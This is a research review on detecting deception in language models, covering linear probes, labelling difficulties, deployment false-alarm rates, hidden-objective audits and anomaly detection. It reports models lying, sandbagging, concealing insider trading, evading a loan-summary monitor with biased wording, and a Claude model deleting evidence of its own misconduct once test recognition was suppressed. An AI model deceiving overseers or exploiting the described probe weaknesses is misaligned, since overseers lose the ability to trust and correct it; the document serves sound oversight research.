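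This assumes that a model represents its verdicts on different subjects in some common form. Smith and colleagues say the easiest case would be a single feature that has to activate whenever the model lies or deceives. They also describe how the assumption could fail. A chess program may often win by discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside and exposes an enemy piece to attack by another, without representing discovered attacks anywhere. Its search finds each one separately. Smith and colleagues doubt that language models work in exactly this way, but deception could similarly be a pattern in behaviour with no common cause inside the model.

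Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the mismatch idea in *The Geometry of Lies*, using Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from four open models. In some cases, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question even though it has been shown to know it. In others, it really doesn't know. Both replies are often the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", so the lie cannot be identified from the wording.

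The researchers took 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 questions about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer. They put the same scripted denials after every question, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction contains no information about hazardous subjects, and the model did not choose to tell any of the lies used to compute it. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

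The result somewhat supports the mismatch argument, since the method did not require interpreting the hazardous material. However, a text classifier could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question. The template and the denial are also the same as the benchmark's.

### A chess engine that reports a draw

To see what the mismatch argument needs, suppose a chess player has been offered a draw and asks an engine for advice. Like AlphaZero's network, the engine scores the position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It computes a score of 0.9 for her but tells her that the position is drawn.

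If she can read the engine's numerical evaluation, she can see that its verbal report contradicts it. She can do this without knowing why the position is winning, even if the reason is a pattern that no grandmaster has ever recognised.

She does need a translation, but of only one concept. She must know which internal number is the evaluation and that the engine relies on it to choose moves. She can test this by letting the engine play on from many positions and checking whether it plays for a win when the number is high. The rules of chess supply the concept of winning that she and the engine must share.

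A mismatch alone doesn't establish strategic deception, because the engine's display could be faulty. Suppose its developers had rewarded it whenever a user accepted a draw. She could then check whether it misreports only to players likely to follow its advice, and whether it changes its reports when they become suspicious. She can describe all these experiments in existing words.

### When every statement is true

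Now suppose the engine reports only that material is equal, her king is exposed and she has four minutes left. All of this is true, but it omits the pattern that makes the position winning, a pattern she has no concept for, and she accepts the draw.

The omission can still be deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can deceive by making true statements that imply something false, or by staying silent. Its examples include Bill Clinton saying "There is no improper relationship" so that people would believe there had never been one. Fallis argues in *Lying and omissions* that half-truths can be as misleading and dangerous as outright lies.

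In this version, she can still discover that the engine misled her. The evaluation contradicts her conclusion that the position was level, even though it contradicts none of the engine's statements. A detector would therefore have to compare the evaluation with what she came to believe. The missing concept would explain how the engine misled her, but she can tell that it did without learning the concept.

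This is easy in chess because every consideration can be measured on one scale, from losing to winning, that the player and the engine share. An engineer who supervises a company's servers may have no such scale. Suppose her model proposes a plan and truthfully lists several effects, but omits one that nobody has a concept for. The omission misleads her if knowing about the effect would have changed her decision, which depends on what she would think of it if she understood it. She could ask, "Have you left out anything that would change my mind?", and a truthful answer would be enough to protect her. But to check the answer, someone would have to know how she would react to information that nobody can yet explain to her.

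It is unclear whether such an omission gives her a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) describes a dispute over whether deception must aim at false beliefs or can also consist in preventing people from acquiring true ones. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* distinguishes deception from withholding information. She might falsely believe that the list of effects is complete, but every useful list leaves something out, so an alarm that responded to every omission would go off for all of them. The model's omission may also be innocent, since it has no word for the effect either. The chess engine is harder to excuse, because it could have said that the position was winning for reasons it could not explain.

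Omissions are hard to label even when they involve ordinary facts. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that stated a fact and offered an incentive to mislead, without telling the model to mislead. A second model judged the replies on a scale from 0 to 100, and they averaged 6.2 for fabrication and 49.7 for omission. The judge agreed with a human on whether a reply omitted something in 82% of 120 hand-labelled cases. Some disagreements arose because the judge penalised replies for leaving out details that the user's question did not call for.

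*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that models misled by omission, euphemism, selective framing or invented details without being told to deceive. Several replies labelled deceptive disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful ones did. In both studies, people understood what was missing and only had to decide whether it mattered. If nobody had a concept for the missing fact, a judge would have nothing to compare the reply with.

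Premise (a) therefore holds for false reports and for true statements that lead people to a wrong conclusion on a scale they share with the model. It is doubtful for omissions whose importance people could judge only by learning a new concept.

### Why researchers lack confident labels

Premise (c) is doubtful even for ordinary subjects. Smith and colleagues, who favour work on deception detectors, think the main obstacle to progress is the lack of unambiguous test cases. In their view, three questions often have no clear answer.

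#### Is the behaviour strategic or a reflex?

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators whatever the insect does. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, and this is the kind of deception that matters for a strategic AI system. Some cases are hard to place, such as a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

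The same doubt applies to a model in an earlier study, which researchers trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself that made the decisions. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this or acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

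If researchers label a reflex "deceptive", they could penalise a detector that identifies strategic deception perfectly but does not respond to reflexes.

#### Is the model playing a part?

MASK, a test of honesty, includes a scenario in which a secret service agent has concealed a security breach and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but added descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and calm expression, as though writing a story. Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and the larger and newer models generally found most MASK scenarios unconvincing. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini often suggested an AI safety researcher. These questions may have drawn attention to how artificial the scenarios were, so the answers do not show how the models interpreted the scenarios while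 replying to them.

In another case, from an early version of a Liars' Bench test that has since been revised, the user says that a correct answer will help him build a bioweapon and that a wrong one will do no harm, then demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B frequently chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. The letter alone looks like a deliberate lie, but a model trying to fool the user would hardly have told him. It may have been trying to refuse while still giving him a letter.

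#### Has the prompt changed what the model believes?

Researchers often use a neutral conversation to determine what a model believes, then assume it still believes this in another conversation where it says the opposite. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen until it was questioned extensively with convincing evidence or given contrived prompts resembling jailbreaks. When they instead told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the claim after a message saying that it could stop role-playing. They conclude that the first instruction had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

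Asking the model what it believes does not settle such cases, because a model that is keeping up a lie will also lie about its beliefs.

A reply can be badly labelled even when the model's belief is known. In another MASK scenario, a church's staff know that the building has rodents. The model admitted this to a visitor but invented a reassurance that the animals stayed well away from event areas. MASK recorded the reply as honest because it tests only whether the model lied about the staff's knowledge.

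### Five workarounds and a proposal

Researchers could look for statements that a model knows to be false, without considering its intentions. Such statements are easier to elicit, and Smith and colleagues suggest that follow-up questions might force a deceiver to tell a detectable lie. But researchers would still have to know what the model believed and decide whether a line in a story counts as false. They would also miss true but misleading statements unless somebody asked the right follow-up question. The chess player would catch her engine by asking whether the position was winning, but the engineer may not know what to ask.

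If a model openly states a plan to deceive in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, its answer can be labelled deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models. However, it labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan, and a detector tested against these labels might only have learned to recognise talk about deception. Future models may conceal their plans, write them in code or reason without words.

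Developers can also try to train a known belief into a model, for example with invented documents that treat it as fact. They then have to check whether the model believes it, which is the original problem again. Implausible beliefs are especially unlikely to take hold. Training the model not to confess makes it a more realistic liar but removes some of the evidence of what it believes.

Models that act in the world offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. But their actions also have more possible explanations. Smith and colleagues thought in late 2025 that current models might not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

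Detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, but Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can currently confirm this. A company would want that confirmation before pausing a product solely because a detector raised an alarm.

One proposal for future work is to test lie detectors in games that reward lying. Two equally good players should each win half the time. If one of them receives a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector is useful, and nobody has to label any lies to show this. However, the detector could help by detecting something other than lies, such as which role a player has. Current models may also be unable to lie well without writing out their reasoning, and anyone who can read that reasoning could spot the lie without a detector.

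#### Verifying what a model believes

In 2026, Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to misbehave for study, and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they were supposedly hiding. They then trained 13 models of their own and discarded replies in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

Some of these models learned to treat the user as a woman and to deny knowing her gender. The team tested this belief with tasks that depended on it indirectly. For example, when translating an English sentence about a trip to a bakery into French, one model used the feminine forms of "went" and "pleased". The stronger pair of gender models behaved as intended in 78% of these cases. A comparable model from Liars' Bench, trained to treat the user as a man, did so in 49%.

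This is better evidence of belief than a denial on its own, and people could gather it using only their knowledge of French grammar. But as Cooney acknowledges, proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection. Researchers can build tests only from lies that some method can already detect, so the tests leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

How much this circularity matters depends on what people want from a detector. Cooney distinguishes a weak hope, that detectors will help auditors find misbehaviour, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. The circularity is a serious problem for the strong hope, but to meet the weak one, researchers may only need to show that a detector helps catch harmful behaviour.

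### Vocabulary, belief or data

None of the disputed cases depends on a concept that humans lack. Everyone can understand what Gemma wrote after its wrong letter, and learning more of its concepts would not obviously reveal whether it had meant to deceive. More data of the same kind would not help much either, since Liars' Bench already contains 72,863 replies and new ones collected in the same way would raise the same doubts. However, researchers have no agreed examples of a highly capable model scheming on its own initiative.

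The main difficulty is attributing beliefs and goals to models. Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so observers who know two of them can often infer the third. An animal's desires are fairly easy to guess, so observers can infer its beliefs from its actions. This is harder with a language model, because its desires are uncertain, its apparent beliefs shift with the prompt, and in a plain conversation its words are the only actions it takes.

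There may also be no exact answer to what someone believes. A person who says she left her keycard at home may have no settled belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Smith and colleagues compare this to an indeterminacy of translation. The comparison recalls Davidson's interpreter, who has to work out both meanings and beliefs from the same behaviour. Detecting deception therefore requires translating a model's behaviour into human talk of belief and desire, but only for the claims an overseer is checking.

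Vocabulary could become a problem again if models have nothing stable enough to call a belief. "Deception" would then be a human concept with no machine counterpart, and researchers might need a new term for Gemini's state when it insisted that it was Qwen. Smith and colleagues, however, expect strategic deception to be identifiable in AI systems that exhibit it, as it is in intelligent animals, and attribute the present uncertainty to the test cases. If they are wrong, overseers will need a few new words for the ways a model can hold a claim to be true, but not a word for everything it makes claims about.

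## How well deception probes work

Premise (b) of the argument for targeted detection is that models carry readable traces of the properties that matter for safety. A trace of deception would be most useful if it looked the same in every setting, because researchers could then learn to read it from simple lies and rely on it elsewhere. Researchers lack agreed examples of a model scheming on its own initiative, so they have tested probes on lies that models told under instruction, under pressure or after special training.

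### Learning from paired instructions

Much of this work builds on a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). To train it, they ran simple true statements through Llama 3.3 70B under two instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the default pair, which tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. Goldowsky-Dill's team inserted the same statement as the model's reply both times, for example "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and left out the activations for its last five tokens. The remaining activations end at "The blue whale is the", when the sentence could still turn out true or false. Because the words are identical in both versions, the probe can only learn from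 how the instruction changed the model's activations.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) rebuilt this design on a smaller model in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They explain that the difference between the two sets of activations is meant to represent an intention to finish the sentence deceptively.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe in situations that had little in common with simple factual statements. In some, the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that the probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

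AUROC does not show how well a probe works at any particular threshold, so researchers often set the threshold to flag 1% of honest replies (a 1% false-positive rate) and measure recall, the share of deceptive replies the probe flags. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, recall fell to 73.2%. The threshold doesn't affect AUROC, so the probe may still rank replies as well as the original study reported.

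### One English word, several patterns

Natarajan and colleagues found that the same generic instructions produced a much weaker probe on Gemma 2 9B. Its mean AUROC was 0.689 across ten datasets, including parts of MASK and Liars' Bench. It scored 0.984 on one dataset and 0.374 on another, which is worse than guessing.

They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, true statements, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. When they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

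They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception from a published taxonomy, such as white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. They also wrote pairs that varied only the phrasing of the generic instructions. The probe that did best on a small validation sample had a mean AUROC of 0.721 across the ten datasets. When the researchers instead picked the best taxonomy probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the mean rose to 0.797. The gains were very uneven, as these five datasets show:

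| Dataset | Generic probe | Best taxonomy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (Liars' Bench) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on known facts (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Choosing the best of 16 probes after seeing their scores exaggerates the gain, because some of the top score will be due to luck. But luck doesn't explain all of the gain. Natarajan and colleagues also split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. That probe ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They then made a new test set for each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three in eight of the 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe in 12.

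Probes trained on examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate deceptive from honest replies, and the generic probe used the wrong part of that information. However, each of these probes may have relied on a quirk of its own dataset rather than on deception.

One error suggests what the generic probe was detecting. In a MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answers truthfully. The generic probe flagged this answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may respond when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for lying. If so, it detects something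 closer to stepping out of a role than to deception.

The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave such similar scores to the same replies that they probably detect the same pattern. Those for bluffs, concealment, overt lies and partial truths formed a looser group. The probe for counterfeiting matched none of the others, although English speakers use "counterfeit" and "forgery" almost interchangeably. The model's categories of deception may differ from people's, the kind of mismatch that Hewitt and colleagues expect behind familiar labels. The groups could also reflect the exact wording of the instructions, since each kind of deception had only one pair of instructions.

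Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception they fear most and build a probe for each. This supports targeted detection, but with targets narrower than "deception". It also gives the vocabulary camp a clear example of a human word that does not correspond to one pattern in a model. However, improving the probes did not require new words, because more specific English ones were enough.

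#### Counting directions

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found many directions that a probe could use to detect deception, far more than the number of groups Natarajan and colleagues found. They asked six models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters to argue for correct or incorrect answers to exam questions, and trained a linear probe to tell the arguments apart. They then removed the direction the probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for one model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for two larger ones.

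Every example came from the same task, so these are not counts of different kinds of deception. A model may store one distinction redundantly, so that a new probe can still find it after researchers remove a direction. Boxo and colleagues also concede that a model asked to argue for a wrong answer may not really be deceiving. Their result does mean that a probe could use any of many directions, and some may carry over to new settings better than others.

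Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for activation directions that generalize to new settings. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests of concealed insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and used labelled examples from each new setting to select 8 to 15 of them. A probe restricted to these directions, with its weights still fitted on role-play, scored 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.832 on sandbagging.

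An overseer facing an unfamiliar kind of deception would not have those labelled examples. Yoo and Skapars therefore showed a language model the role-play replies at the two extremes of each direction. The model described in English how they differed and rated how likely the difference was to carry over. Using only the 19 highest-rated directions gave scores of 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging, which closed 78% and 25% of the gap. Yoo and Skapars report that the directions that carried over seemed to represent a more abstract contrast, while those the original probe relied on seemed to represent surface features of the role-play. Existing English was good enough to identify many of the useful directions for insider trading, but helped much less for sandbagging.

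### Lies that nobody instructed

Deployed models may lie without anyone telling them to. Luikham, who compared instructed deception with the spontaneous kind in Llama 3.1 70B, found that probes transferred better in one direction than in the other:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
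| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |

Instructed and spontaneous deception overlap in the model's activations. Luikham measured the cosine between their directions, which is 1 when two directions are the same and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Some of the evidence is causal. When Luikham subtracted the direction for instructed fabrication from the activations, about 97% of the replies that had contained spontaneous fabrications became honest. Subtracting random directions made 35% of them honest. This difference is large, although it comes from a small number of fabrications.

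Finer distinctions did not transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception. A probe that perfectly separated fabrication, omission and honesty in instructed replies identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The signal of deception also appeared late, so a probe trained on spontaneous deception could give little warning. Its AUROC was just 0.604 immediately before the model began to reply.

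Lies that come from training are harder to detect than lies induced by prompts. Cooney and colleagues first tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then tested their 13 models with hidden beliefs, measuring balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. For the three detectors that used activations or the probabilities of answers, the median fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies whose hidden belief was visible in that reasoning.

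A model may also use different patterns to recognise deception and to deceive. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) trained probes on the activations of two models while they judged whether replies were deceptive. The probes worked well on this task, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. The same probe directions scored 0.66 to 0.69 on activations from when the models wrote deceptive replies themselves, and random directions could often match those scores.

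Some studies run one model's text through another and probe the second model's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained probes on GLM-4.7-Flash and tested them by replaying the actions of Gemini agents through that model. The probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979, but it had no access to Gemini's activations. This result is closer to a measure of how well GLM's activations can be used to detect falsification in Gemini's actions than to a test of what Gemini was computing.

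### Why some probes score below chance

*The Truth Was Never Gone* tested whether a deceptive model has learned to hide the truth when a truth probe scores below chance on it. The test was a game in which a model receives a secret value of 0 or 1 and should report it honestly to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. The researcher trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave every rival the wrong answer.

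A probe trained to read the secret value only from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Another probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the secret value was still readable. The secret value and the answer the game requires are always opposites with a rival but always the same with an ally, where training labels for one are also labels for the other. A probe that tracks the required answer will therefore rank the rival conversations backwards. On those conversations, the first probe's AUROC for the required answer is 0.994, exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the secret value.

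The improved probe had about twice as many training examples and needed labelled examples of the deception it was meant to detect, which an overseer may not have. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything like a belief. The study shows that a below-chance score is weak evidence that a model has lost or hidden the truth, but it does not establish why probes in other work scored below chance.

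It also found that retraining a probe for each new situation can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B played the game under a reworded instruction, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained under the original wording scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes had perfect scores on new conversations with allies.

Al Zami and colleagues report that when Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing the answers to the hazardous questions in Liars' Bench, the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12 at layer 20. A probe trained the same way at layer 40 scored 0.936. The network contained the information, but the layer-20 probe mostly ranked the replies backwards.

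### More varied training data

Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid the quirks of individual datasets by having models play honest and deceptive characters and averaging the activations for each group. On Llama, the difference between the averages had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across several datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. Training ordinary probes on pooled datasets helped almost as much, except on the hazardous questions. The method also beat single-dataset probes on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen it scored 0.453 and they scored 0.559. Getting Qwen to stay in character more often did not solve the problem. Even a method that works well on several model families may therefore have to be checked on each new one.

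The strongest evidence for premise (b) comes from probes trained on a much larger dataset. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 families of examples. They looked only for statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. In the training examples, each falsehood contradicts something already established in the conversation, so the text is enough to label it. They also used more flexible probes, including a small network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens, so falsehood need not lie along a single direction.

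The researchers tested these probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. After each step, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". In one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored only the agent's actions. Performance improved as the training set grew.

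The researchers counted the steps before an agent began its side task as innocent, even though the secret instructions were already present. This helps address the familiar worry that the probe merely detected an instruction to misbehave, because such a probe would have raised false alarms on those steps.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying, and the researchers removed the written reasoning so that the conversations had the same form. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting. Because the activations came from two different models, something other than the lie might have separated them, but the researchers had trained the probe on their general collection,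 not on these denials.

This success weakens the argument that every kind of deception needs its own probe. Natarajan and colleagues used linear probes trained on small sets of facts, and a more flexible probe with a broader training set may cover several patterns at once. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues have a narrower target, because they do not try to detect misleading statements that are true, such as an accurate list of a plan's effects that leaves out the important one.

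Most training examples for deception probes are artificial, and few contain written reasoning. Training pressure can also weaken a detector that worked well in early tests.

### Probes in production

Probes are already in commercial use on public versions of Gemini, where they check users' messages for requests for help with cyberattacks. They do not test whether Gemini is deceiving anyone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed these probes.

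Harmful requests are easier to label than deception, because researchers can judge a request without knowing what the model believes. They are still hard to detect reliably, because someone defending a network may ask much the same questions as someone attacking it. Probes trained on short prompts also did badly on long ones. A probe that averages its scores across a long document can miss a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless words, so one new design uses the highest scores instead.

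The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error rate by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to a language model, though the margins of error were wide. None of these methods did much to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

Companies often replace their models and would rather not build new probes each time. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction that separated safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the main set of prompts and 0.053 on another.

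The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts from a collection chosen to sound alarming, so they were partly detecting how dangerous a request sounded. Tsatsos did not test deception. The study suggests that a probe can keep working after an ordinary model update, but a probe for lies may not, especially if the update changes how or when the model lies.

### What the figures mean at deployment scale

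A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds that matter in practice. The layer-40 probe that scored 0.936 on hazardous questions flagged none of the 139 lies when Al Zami and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, although it ranked most of the lies above honest answers to similar questions. Even when the researchers set thresholds using honest answers from each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *AgentDecept*, the probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of falsifications at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

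Even good recall leads to many false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a model writes a million replies a day, of which one in 10,000 is deceptive. Take a probe with the corrected recall of 73.2% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

- It flags about 73 of the 100 deceptive replies.
- It also flags about 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones.

Only about one in 138 alarms is real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the probe could flag only about one honest reply in 13,700. Researchers would need tens of thousands of honest replies to measure a rate that low, but one of the held-out tests that Al Zami and colleagues used contained 498.

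The probe would still be useful as a first filter. It would reduce a million replies to about 10,000, which a slower and more expensive monitor could check, much as Google DeepMind sends uncertain requests to a language model. But the 27 deceptive replies that the probe missed would never reach the second monitor. If the probe missed them because its training data lacked that kind of deception, it would probably keep missing that kind.

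## Dangers that nobody has named in advance

Researchers who learn that a probe misses one kind of deception can collect examples of that kind and retrain it. They cannot do this for a danger they have never thought of. The fourth premise of the argument for a shared vocabulary is that dangerous reasoning may use concepts nobody has labelled. This premise leads to the objection that targeted detection catches only the properties someone thought to target.

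Suppose an overseer has error-free detectors for *n* dangerous properties, *P₁* to *Pₙ*. She runs them all on a new model and none detects anything, so she knows that the model lacks these properties. To conclude that it is safe, she also needs to know that every dangerous model would have at least one of them. None of her detectors tests that assumption, although a longer list would make it more plausible.

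A deception detector would catch some dangers that nobody has named, since a model usually has to hide a harmful plan. But a model can do harm without hiding anything, for instance when it doesn't represent the outcome as harmful.

Real detectors make mistakes, so it is hard to rule out even one named danger. Nanda argues that researchers can find evidence for or against deception, but that rigorously proving its absence seems incredibly hard because they may have missed it. He asks whether they would first need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99%. In principle, they could run only the part they understood, but current explanations of networks are probably too incomplete for that part to be much use.

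The coverage objection does not by itself show that people need new concepts. They may have overlooked a danger they could describe in a sentence, in which case they need to search better. They need new concepts only if they still could not understand the danger after finding it.

### Finding a property and then naming it

Overseers can add to their list of dangers while they examine a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a goal nobody had told them about. The researchers trained a language model on documents about invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others it had only read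 about. It had apparently acquired the general goal of doing whatever reward models score highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how the researchers had trained it. Three of them could inspect its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find it.

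The three successful teams had no detector for this goal when they started. But the goal was easy to express in English, and the training data contained documents that described the flaws. The teams also knew the exercise had something to find, whereas an overseer who finds nothing in an ordinary model has to decide when to stop looking.

Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Google DeepMind cited in defence of partial understanding, also began partly with an open-ended search. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes using a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with an early version from the later stages of training. Researchers ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activation had risen on several sets of prompts. On prompts that tempted the model to misbehave, some of the features that rose most were those for fake or suspicious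 content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. The model had also begun to say more often that it thought it was being tested. The researchers wanted to know whether it behaved well partly because it recognised tests, even when it didn't say so.

The researchers chose 14 directions in the activations that seemed related to this recognition. Ten were autoencoder features, including one labelled "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. They suppressed each direction in turn while the model responded to 100 artificial scenarios.

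Without any intervention, the model mentioned being in a test in over 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less. For most directions, misbehaviour stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. In one scenario, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window, when the system would not log the deletion. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

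The rise in misbehaviour from 0% to roughly 8% that Google DeepMind cited is the largest effect among 14 directions on one set of prompts. Suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and had no effect in scenarios about financial crime. Suppressing ten random features just as strongly caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model probably doesn't fully explain the effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios, so test recognition explains only part of the newer model's improvement.

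If a model recognises that it is being tested, a good result on another property an overseer is checking may be unreliable. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised the tests. A deception detector might also have missed the problem, because Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, though it calls its experiments far from airtight. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply made the model pay more attention to its ethical principles.

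Overseers who have named a property can look for it in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, the effects on its behaviour have been modest.

Existing vocabulary still shaped the search. A language model wrote most of the feature labels, and the researchers selected four features that interested them and relabelled those by hand. The lists of features that had risen most also included "word fragments and partial tokens" and "Japanese characters and specific English words". Those labels may be accurate, but unnamed concepts are also likely to get vague labels like these, and an auditor looking for something worrying would pass over them. As a precaution, researchers could suppress every feature that had changed, whatever its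 label, and investigate those whose suppression affected behaviour.

### Flagging unusual processing

Overseers may be able to detect a danger without naming it. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano proposed in 2022, flags inputs that a model processes in an unusual way. It relies on a trusted set of inputs on which the overseers believe the model works normally.

In a simple version, they record the activations for every trusted input. They compute the average, *μ*, and the covariance matrix, *Σ*, which describes how much the activations vary and which of them vary together. A new input with activations *x* then gets the score

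*√[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]*.

The Mahalanobis distance is large when an activation *x* lies far from the average of the trusted activations in a direction in which they hardly vary. The overseers can compute it without any examples of dangerous behaviour.

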